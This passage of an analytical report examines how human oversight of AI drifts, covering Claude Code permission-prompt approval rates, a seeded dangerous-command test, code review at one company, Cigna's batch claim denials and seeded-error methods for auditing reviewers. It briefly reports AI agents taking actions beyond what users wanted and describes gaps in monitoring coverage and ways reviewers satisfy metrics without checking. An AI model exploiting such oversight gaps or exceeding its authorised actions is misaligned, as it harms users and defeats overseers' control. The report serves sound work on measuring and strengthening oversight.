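If an airline's recorders can reveal 40 kinds of departure and its analysts report on 20, the coefficient is 0.5. If new recorders can reveal 80 kinds and the analysts still report on 20, the coefficient rises to 0.75.

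An airline could track each finding through ICAO's eight steps to see where progress stops. If an audit produced ten targets, and the airline analysed nine, funded changes for three and measured the results of one, the main obstacle would be funding, which a review board of line pilots would do little to fix.

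## What do existing records show about human review of AI?

AI review is a person's check of an AI system's output, proposed action or release before it takes effect. As with a cockpit cross-check, a reviewer who skips it will usually see no difference. AI review takes three common forms:

- An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, asks a person for permission before it takes a step such as deleting a file.
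- A person checks a finished output, such as computer code or a recommendation to refuse an insurance claim, before anyone acts on it.
- A manager or committee decides whether a company may release a new AI system.

Approval rates for release decisions are hard to interpret because a company makes so few of them. A committee that refuses a quarter of releases on average still has about a 6% chance of approving ten in a row. Records would also need to show what the committee knew. NASA's launch reviewers, for example, examined every flight but relied on the project engineers' conclusions. People approve AI actions and check AI outputs often enough for rates to be useful.

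### Permission prompts

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

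The share of prompts that users refused had therefore fallen from 7% to 3%. This looks like drift, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts or what dates either figure covers, or whether it calculated both the same way. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, users may have paid less attention, or the mix of prompts may have changed. For example, if users refuse 2% of routine prompts and 12% of risky ones, they refuse 7% overall when half the prompts are risky and 3% when a tenth are.

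Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to run the project's tests, because a user can reject a plan if they prefer a different approach.

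The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If a user's rules let through 80 of 100 commands and the user refuses one of the other 20, the approval rate is 95%, but the user has reviewed only a fifth of the commands.

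The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, the clearest trend in Anthropic's figures. Whether this counts as drift depends on the instructions people work under. Changing the setting goes against instructions for an employee whose company requires approval of each command, but not for a programmer working alone.

### How users change with experience

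An earlier Anthropic study, which the blog The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users. According to the trade site Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

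The interruptions suggest that some experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Approval records alone would make it look as if they had stopped supervising. The size of the switch is debatable. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption, and The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often".

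The interruption rate per turn may also overstate how closely experienced users watched, because an agent that doesn't stop for permission can do more in each turn. If new users' turns averaged five actions and experienced users' turns averaged ten, new users interrupted once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.9 times. People also interrupt to add information or because they've changed their minds, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error.

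Only heavy users reach 750 sessions, and they may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The figures can't show that individuals changed unless they cover the same people throughout. Anthropic described the shift as "a steady accumulation of trust", but noted that the default settings require approval of each action, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. The data on approvals and interruptions don't show how many errors users caught.

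### A test with known dangerous commands

Anthropic later measured that directly with a seeded error, a known fault placed among real items to find out whether reviewers notice it. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 12% and 16%.

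The same commands also went through auto mode, in which a second AI system judges each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so having a tester check everything auto mode let through would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command and counting the testers who never reached it. Anthropic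 does not say whether the study did this.

Working developers might do better or worse than the testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, like a crew on a line check, but they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, because it wasn't theirs. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. That rate normally matters because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. The testers here caught so few dangerous commands that false alarms could only make their performance look worse.

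Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on a harder set, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice assumes people check more carefully when more is at stake, which the experiment did not test.

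Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The ranking could reverse across all sessions, depending on how often the software flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. The comparison also leaves out harmful actions that users stopped, so it can't show what share of harmful actions users catch in real work.

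Later approval rates will be hard to compare with these. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Increasingly, the people who still see a prompt for every command will be those who asked for one, and they may well be more careful than the average earlier user.

### Code review at one company

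*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's developers submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues can comment on and approve before the changes are merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

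A study of 802 developers covered 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the developers' company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total volume had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a reviewer approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers expanded from 19% of pull requests to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume shows where the extra work went, assuming that the earlier percentages describe early 2025:

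| What people did | Per 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Same scale, April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. People seem to have kept doing the same amount of close review as the volume of pull requests grew, which fits Rasmussen's view that workload pushes practice towards whatever takes less effort.

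Greater trust in AI seems a less likely reason that people commented on a smaller share of the work. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged or closed. Part of the reason may be that an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points.

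Some of the fall in human review resulted from a management decision, late in the period, to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If the company's rules allow this, those pull requests comply without a human reviewer. The study doesn't report what the rules required before or after the change, so it shows that practice changed a lot but not how far it departed from written procedure.

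He and colleagues looked for indirect signs that more bad code was getting through, and found little. Nobody counted the faults that reviewers caught or missed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers consider nearly flat. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, though an unmerged pull request may have been abandoned by its author rather than refused by a reviewer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors fixed bugs more often after submitting AI-written code, but they also added features more often, so they may just have been busier.

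These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm. The researchers counted how many pull requests were reversals but did not identify which changes were reversed, so they could not compare changes that a person had reviewed with changes that nobody had. People also have to notice a fault before they reverse the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code becoming harder to maintain. They studied one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and other companies may not have seen the same growth.

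### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Human review had become very quick in some places before the current generation of AI. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those allowed for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

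Issuing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, spread over all the doctors involved. One medical director denied 121,000 in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

Cigna (2023) accused the media of misrepresenting the process. In Cigna's account, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. The checks happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care, and a physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis. Cigna also said the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.

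The two accounts describe different groups of claims. If Cigna's 94% applied to the two months in 2022, the 300,000 denials would be the remaining 6% of about 5 million claims. A person would have reviewed only the denials, so the 94% doesn't measure how doctors judged claims. Cigna also said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. A second may be enough if matching codes decides the claim, since a doctor then has little to add, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a file if the decision calls for medical judgment.

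Neither side published how often a doctor refused to sign a denial, or how many denials were wrong. Appeals reveal some errors. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial of one patient's $350 vitamin D test before an outside reviewer overturned it, seven months after the test. But Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, appeals could reveal only 1,500 of the errors.

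The case may show a gap between procedure and practice, but it does not show drift. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system more than a decade earlier, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, and that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors. By his account, the process was designed for quick sign-off.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue without deciding whether Cigna broke the law. Courthouse News reported that the surviving claims concern Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is necessary. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people.

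### What a high approval rate can mean

Of these records, only Anthropic's experiment measured how many errors reviewers caught:

| Record | What it counts | Time covered | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, approval rates | Permission prompts, number not given | Two separate figures in 2026 | Not measured |
| The Greek Courier, Anthropic's study of experience | Sessions and turns | Grouped by users' experience, not by date | Not measured |
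| Anthropic, seeded test | 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each | One experiment | 13.6% |
| He and colleagues | 196,212 pull requests | 28 months | Not measured |
| ProPublica, Cigna | Over 300,000 denials | Two months of 2022 | Not measured |

An approval rate combines three things: how often the system proposes something bad, how often the reviewer catches it, and how often the reviewer refuses something good. If d is the share of proposals that are dangerous, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of safe proposals that the reviewer refuses, then

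approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

Very different combinations give the 97% that Anthropic reported. In these invented examples, each reviewer sees 1,000 prompts:

| | Dangerous prompts | Share caught | Safe prompts refused | Approval rate | Dangerous prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 1 | 100% | 2.9% | 97% | 0 |
| Good system, absent reviewer | 1 | 0% | 3.0% | 97% | 1 |
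| Bad system, weak reviewer | 200 | 13.6% | 0.35% | 97% | 173 |

A high approval rate may mean that the system works well or that the reviewer isn't checking. When dangerous commands are rare, even a perfect reviewer hardly changes the rate, because nearly all refusals are of safe commands that the user disliked for some other reason. A falling refusal rate may likewise mean that the system is improving or that the reviewer is giving up, and telling these apart requires an independent measure of how many errors there were to catch. Someone who approves a pull request without comment may have read it carefully for an hour or not at all, and a doctor who signs every denial may or may not have reviewed the cases.

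## Which measurements would show that AI review is drifting?

An airline can measure drift because it has a written procedure and records of how closely crews followed it in earlier years. An organisation that employs people to check AI output needs the same two things. Suppose a software company has its developers review code that AI agents write. Its procedure might be:

1. Read the description of the task, then every changed line.
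2. Open the test results. If the change affects logins, payments or stored data, run the code as well.
3. Write one sentence on what the change does and one on how it could fail.
4. Approve, edit or reject each change separately.
5. Send back any change of more than 400 lines so that the developer who requested it can split it up.
6. Review the change again if anyone alters it after approval.

Software can record whether a reviewer followed steps 2 to 6, but it can't record whether they read the change, only how long it was open on the screen.

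For a baseline, the company could record how reviewers work during the second, third and fourth months under the procedure, skipping the first because some reviewers will still be following their old habits. The company should also store each item's length and type, the AI model that produced it and the version of the procedure in force, so that analysts can later compare similar items reviewed under the same rules. In its guidance *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to write down their sampling method, target accuracy and tolerances in a test plan. Setting the tolerances before seeing any results makes it harder to explain away a bad one.

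A baseline shows how reviewers worked at the start, when they may already have been working badly. If they skimmed from the first day, later measurements could show no drift. The company therefore has to test how many faults they catch during the baseline period as well as afterwards.

Monitoring should also check that reviewers' decisions take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a proposed action through the whole system to see whether the reviewer gets the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path, and whether a changed action needs new approval. The author's approval queue failed this check. The gust lock on the Gulfstream that crashed at Bedford had a similar hidden weakness.

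### What logs can show

Review software can supply several measures at little cost, and the company can plot each on a control chart with a fixed centre line. Every one of them can also move for an innocent reason:

| Change in the log | What it could mean | Innocent change that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per 100 lines | Reviewers are skimming | The code is simpler, or reviewers know it better |
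| Reviewers open the test results less often | They are approving without evidence | A new screen shows the results without a click |
| Fewer edits | Reviewers accept whatever the AI produces | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| More approvals within seconds of each other | Reviewers approve in batches without reading | They read several changes, then enter the decisions together |
| A longer queue | Reviewers are under growing pressure to hurry | A holiday or product launch has caused a brief backlog |

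A shrinking queue is not reassuring by itself, since the company may have hired more reviewers or the existing ones may have started approving faster. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, propose tracking how long items have been in the queue together with approvals per hour, time spent on each item and how often reviewers override the AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar list, which includes reviewers' edits, for banks and other financial firms. It notes that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states.

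Review time is hard to interpret without the length of the change being reviewed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request labelled as AI-written changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would read the AI-labelled one about 60% faster, at 6.6 lines a minute instead of 4.1, but the average time per item would stay the same. The measure also has to count only time spent reviewing. He and colleagues measured from the first human review to the merge or closure of a pull request, which includes hours when nobody was looking at it.

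Reviewers can spend longer on an item and still miss its faults. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five staff reviewers checked 120 AI-generated video advertisements using faults suggested by AI models. In an exploratory comparison, reviewers without those suggestions marked problems in only 35% of scenes, even in reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes. By majority verdict, reviewers with the suggestions found problems in 65% of scenes in the same advertisements. The extra time did not close that gap, though part of it may come from reviewers accepting suggestions too readily.

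Looking at more evidence probably helps reviewers catch errors, although the most direct test used an AI model as the reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model checked drafts that each contained at most one planted wrong figure, and it could look up lines in company accounts. It caught about a third of the wrong figures with one lookup and all of them with nine. People might open nine documents and read none of them properly, so a company would have to test whether its own reviewers catch more errors when they open more documents.

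Researchers have already calculated some measures from the logs of real reviews, as He and colleagues did at one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares reviews in open-source projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the three quarters to June 2026. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For pull requests with detected AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate. A project that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed the decline in comments on pull requests without detected AI use.

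Part of the fall in comments could still have a harmless cause. The median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024. If AI tools lead developers to write 200 lines instead of 100, and reviewers still make three comments, the rate per line halves even though reviewers are just as attentive. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as reasons to investigate and warn that a stable measure doesn't prove good understanding.

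Logs can also be wrong about whether a review happened. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, but some developers may have read the code on their own computers before submitting it. Logs can make the opposite error by including reviews that no person did. At He and colleagues' company, automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records, which the researchers had to remove before they could measure what people did.

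A high rate of human review can also apply to only a tiny part of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. Even if they miss nothing in those 50, they see only one flagged record in 2,000. A log therefore has to count everything the AI did, including the work that never reached a reviewer.

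### A falling rejection rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items, of which 5% are faulty. The reviewer catches 80% of the faulty items and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, which makes 400 correct rejections and 95 wrong ones, a rejection rate of 4.95%. A year later, the reviewer rejects 2.58% of another 10,000 items.

The AI may now produce fewer faults, the reviewer may be catching fewer, or both. In each row below, the reviewer still wrongly rejects 1% of good items. The last column shows what would happen if the company also slipped in 200 seeded errors and counted them separately:

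| | Real faults | Share caught | Rejection rate | Real faults missed | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 80% | 4.95% | 100 | 160 |
| The AI improved | 200 | 80% | 2.58% | 40 | 160 |
| Both changed | 300 | 54% | 2.58% | 139 | 107 |
| The reviewer got worse | 500 | 33% | 2.58% | 337 | 65 |

The rejection rate is the same in the second and last cases, but the reviewer misses more than eight times as many faults in the last. The company can distinguish the two cases with seeded errors because it knows how many there were. The number of seeded errors caught would rarely fall below 149 by chance if the reviewer still caught 80%, or rise above 78 if the reviewer caught 33%.

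The company can also use the seeded errors to estimate how many real faults the AI produced. A senior developer first checks the rejected items to see which were really faulty. Then

real faults ≈ real faults caught ÷ share of seeded errors caught

This gives 160 ÷ 0.8, or 200 faults, if the AI improved, and 163 ÷ 0.326, or 500, if the reviewer got worse. The estimate is accurate only if the reviewer catches seeded errors and real faults at the same rate. If the reviewer catches 80% of seeded errors but only half of the real faults, which are harder to spot, 160 real faults caught would mean 320 in total. The company would believe it had missed 40 when it had missed 160.

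Confirming a small decline takes many more seeded errors than confirming a collapse. Under the formula given earlier for comparing two periods, a fall in detection from 80% to 33% takes about 14 seeded errors in each period to confirm, and a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290. The 200 in the example would often be too few to confirm the smaller fall.

The middle case, in which both changed, needs particular attention because an improvement in the AI can itself weaken review. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people who labelled images for AI systems. In one of its studies, when only 10% of the images showed what the labellers were looking for, the labellers missed more than half of those images. If the share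 of an AI system's items that are faulty falls from 5% to 2%, a reviewer who is as careful as before may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining faults.

Seeding also changes the prevalence of faults. In the second row of the table, the 200 seeded errors double the number of faults the reviewer encounters, which may make the reviewer more alert than usual. The company should therefore seed errors at a constant rate all year. If it seeded them for only one week a year, it would learn how its reviewers perform when faults are unusually common.

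### Seeded images in baggage screening

Airport security has used seeded errors on a large scale for more than 20 years. The technique, threat image projection, adds a stored picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a fake one. Airports typically add images to 1% to 4% of bags.

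*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The study examined how many images it takes to score a screener fairly, and whether the score predicts how well that person finds real objects.

To answer the first question, they calculated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but a decision about an individual would ideally rest on 0.9. In the first half-year, reaching those levels took 93 and 357 seeded images per screener. By the last half-year, it took 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728. More images were needed because detection of seeded images had risen so much that most screeners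 had similar, high scores, which made them harder to tell apart.

For the second question, the researchers used 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of these attempts. Those who did better on seeded images also did better on the covert tests. If an average screener has a 79% chance of catching an item, one whose seeded score is one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 85%. But the screeners detected a larger share of seeded images than of real objects, perhaps because some seeded images look artificial. An earlier study at an international airport found that screeners considered about a third of seeded images unrealistic.

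Detection may have risen over the four years because screeners became more skilled. They may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was required to replace only a small share each year and reported replacing at least 10%. In that case, detection of the images could rise while detection of real threats stayed the same or fell. An airport could check by comparing detection rates for new and old images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%.

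Seeded images can also reveal drift within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes of screening when the workload was high. It fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. A monthly average would hide this, so an organisation that seeds errors among AI output should record how long the reviewer had been working when each one appeared.

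Screeners receive feedback after every seeded image, so the technique trains them as well as measuring them. But a screener who learns that a bag contains no seeded image may assume it contains no threat, which is one reason Buser and colleagues say airports should keep doing covert tests. The airport's data also left out how often screeners wrongly stopped harmless bags, so a screener could have raised the score just by stopping more bags.

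### Seeding errors into AI review

A company can copy the method by placing faulty code among the changes that its reviewers see, but the faults have to resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how hard this is. Its author planted errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, and the first set was so basic that the models found them straight away. The final set had 100 errors, ten to a paper. Making better errors often meant deleting information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. The equivalent in code would be a missing check, such as a delete function that never confirms that the user owns the file.

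Real faults that reached customers are another good source of seeded changes, because earlier reviewers missed them. The company should vary the sender and timing of the seeded changes so that reviewers can't recognise them, and have someone outside the review team judge how realistic they are. In UK aviation security, the technology company QinetiQ does this for the government and the aviation regulator, checking seeded images for quality and consistency. The review software must also block every seeded change before it reaches the main code, even if a reviewer approves it.

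The company can track drift across a team much sooner than it can score individuals fairly, because each reviewer sees few seeded errors. A reviewer who checks 50 changes a day, one of which contains a seeded error, takes 100 working days to see 100 seeded errors. A team of 20 such reviewers sees 100 in a week.

Testing reviewers with planted errors remains largely a proposal for AI review. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting known bad outputs and counting how many the reviewers detect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls a similar check "habituation testing" and recommends that the system intercept the test actions before they have any effect. The ICO says organisations could, but are not expected to, use "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws to test the people who review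 AI agents' work at frontier AI companies, and found no published test of this kind. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes closest, but its subjects were paid testers in a single session, so it could not show whether detection changes over months of ordinary work.

### Second reviews and later faults

A blind second review tests reviewers on the AI's real faults. The company gives a random sample of approved items to another reviewer, who does not know the first decision. If second reviewers find more faults than they did in the baseline period, the first reviewers may have become less careful.

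Having a second reviewer recheck approved items takes a larger sample than seeding errors, because most approved items are good. In the earlier example, 1.1% of approved items were faulty at the baseline and 3.5% were faulty after the first reviewer got worse. If the second reviewer catches 80% of those faults, the company has to check about 750 approved items in each period to confirm the change, compared with 14 seeded errors. Even a confirmed rise wouldn't prove that review got worse, because the AI may have started producing more faults while the first reviewer caught the same share as before.

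Some disagreements will be differences of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged 125 proposed actions by AI agents and agreed only moderately about which were risky (kappa 0.52). Stricter second reviewers could therefore make the first reviewers appear to have drifted. The company can reduce this problem by having a third person decide whether each disputed item breaks a written rule or contains a demonstrable fault.

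The second reviewer also should not see an AI system's list of suspected faults. In the advertising study, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the AI's suggestions were hidden, but marked 59% when they were shown, close to the other reviewers' 64%. Such agreement may only show that everyone followed the same suggestions. Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the labelling experiment, where most individuals missed the rare images, a majority vote missed even more of them.

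Faults found after approval are the most direct evidence that review failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what human review each AI-generated output received, how much AI assisted the reviewer, and what faults people later found, including when they found them and how severe they were. With such records, He and colleagues could have compared the faults later found in code that a person had reviewed with those in code that no person had reviewed. The comparison would still be unfair if managers sent the riskiest code to human reviewers, since that code might have more faults despite better review.

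These records are slow to show drift, and recent approvals look better than they are. If half of all faults surface within three months of approval and the rest within a year, last month's approvals will appear to have fewer faults than last year's even if nothing has changed. The company should compare approvals at the same age, for example by counting only faults found within 90 days of approval. It also has to allow for changes in the number of users, since twice as many customers may find a fault sooner.

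### Observing reviewers at work

Logs and tests leave out much of what reviewers do, so a company could also have trained observers sit with them and code departures from the written procedure, as LOSA does with crews. LOSA's main categories carry over fairly well:

| LOSA category | Example in code review |
|---|---|
| Threat | A 380-line change arrives an hour before a deadline |
| Error | The reviewer approves it without opening the test results |
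| Undesired state | A faulty change is in the main code, ready to go to customers |

An observer can see why a measure moved. If reviewers open the test results less often, the observer may find that they have stopped checking them, or that a colleague reads the results aloud at the morning meeting. If many reviewers skip the two sentences in step 3, the observer can ask whether writing them ever helps catch problems.

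An apparent rise in departures can also come from stricter observers or clearer definitions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* tried to separate routine comments such as "LGTM" (looks good to me) from other review comments, but its annotators disagreed so often that the categories were merged. Before comparing results from different years, the company would need to give observers written examples and test how well they agree. Nobody appears to have published an observation programme of this kind for people who review AI output.

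Bodkin and colleagues propose a related method, the comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to develop AI. Auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. Someone on the team must be able to explain how each important part works and why the team built it that way. The auditors also look for evidence that this person understood the part when the team approved it. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until it fixes the problem.

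Those consequences make the audit more like a line check than a LOSA observation, and people may prepare for it. The audit shows what a team can explain, which observers and logs may miss, but reveals little about how carefully its members review code on an ordinary day. A team may also do badly for innocent reasons, such as staff turnover or nerves. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Measuring drift takes more audits, about 46 in each period to confirm a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%. No company has yet tried the method.

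### Release decisions

According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at frontier AI companies still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a new system. Their refusal rate would take too long to show drift. If a committee that considers 12 releases a year began refusing 10% of them instead of 25%, confirming the change would take about 97 decisions from before it and 97 from after it, or about eight years of each.

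Each decision contains many smaller steps, however, and a written procedure makes them countable. It could list the safety tests that every release must pass, require all documents to reach the committee two working days before it meets, and have the secretary record what the committee changed. Three measures follow:

| Measure | What a change could mean | Innocent change that would look the same |
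|---|---|---|
| Waived tests increase | The committee accepts weaker evidence to keep to the schedule | More releases are minor updates to which some tests don't apply |
| More documents arrive after the decision | Members decide first and complete the file later | Members read near-final drafts, and staff filed the final versions late |
| Review changes fewer decisions | The committee approves whatever it receives | Teams have learned what the committee wants and fix problems beforehand |

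Suppose each release requires 40 tests and the share waived rises from 2% to 8%. The company could confirm the rise with about 200 tests, or five releases, from each period. This estimate treats the tests as independent, but one rushed release could account for most of the waivers. The company should therefore also count the releases that had any waivers and read the reasons given.

Vaughan's account of NASA shows how all three measures could stay normal while the standard was relaxed. If the committee formally removes a difficult test from the list, nobody has to waive it. If it raises the limit for harmful answers from 1% to 3%, a system that gives harmful answers 2% of the time passes without an exception. The company should therefore keep the original list and limits, and count how many recent releases would have met them. Some changes will be sensible, because a test can become obsolete,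 but the count would show how far the standard had moved.

The company can identify late documents by comparing the time of each final version with the time of the decision. A late safety result matters much more than a late copy of a report that members had already read, because the committee could not have considered the result. Logs of which documents members opened before the meeting would help show what they had seen, though a member may have read a printed copy or heard a briefing.

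To find out why the committee changes fewer decisions, an analyst could compare the first draft of each proposal with the version that reached the meeting. If teams now add tests and fix faults before they submit, review may be working earlier in the process. If the drafts are no better than before and still pass unchanged, the committee has probably become less demanding.

The company could also give the committee a practice file with a planted flaw, such as a safety test that staff ran on an earlier version of the system. If members know it is an exercise, the result shows whether they can find the flaw, much as a simulator session shows whether pilots can fly a procedure. Slipping the file in among real proposals would better test their usual care, but would take hours of senior managers' time for a single result. These measures for release decisions are also proposals, and no AI company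 appears to publish figures for them.

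## Who should hold data on AI reviewers, and what would keep it honest?

Reviewers who think a bad score could get them fired have the same reason as pilots to try to look good on the measure. Airlines reduce that fear with a union agreement, a gatekeeper who keeps names from managers, and legal protection from the regulator. Most organisations that review AI output have no equivalent, and their managers can often look up any reviewer's record in the review software.

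### Satisfying a measure without reviewing

Review time is the easiest measure to fake. If the company flags reviews shorter than five minutes, a reviewer can open a change, answer emails for six minutes and then approve it. A reviewer can also open ten changes at once, so that ten minutes at the desk are recorded as 100 minutes of review.

The company can catch the crudest cases by adding up each reviewer's recorded time for the day. A reviewer who handles 48 changes at a recorded 12 minutes each has logged 9.6 hours of review, which is probably longer than the working day. The software could also count time only while the review window is in front, and stop counting when the mouse is idle. But a reviewer can scroll without reading, and someone who reads a difficult change without moving the mouse would look idle.

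Other measures have similar weaknesses:

| Measure | How to satisfy it without reviewing | What might reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the test results | Click the link and close it at once | The results stay open for only a second or two |
| Writing how the change could fail | Have an AI system write the sentence | The reviewer can't explain it when asked |
| Editing | Rename a variable or correct a comment | The edits never affect what the code does |
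| Rejecting | Send back a few harmless changes each week | A second reviewer finds nothing wrong with them |
| Catching seeded errors | Learn what they look like, or warn colleagues | Reviewers catch old seeded errors much more often than new ones |

Someone who rejects 30% of changes at random will also catch about 30% of the seeded errors without reading a line. The company can remove this advantage with a simple subtraction:

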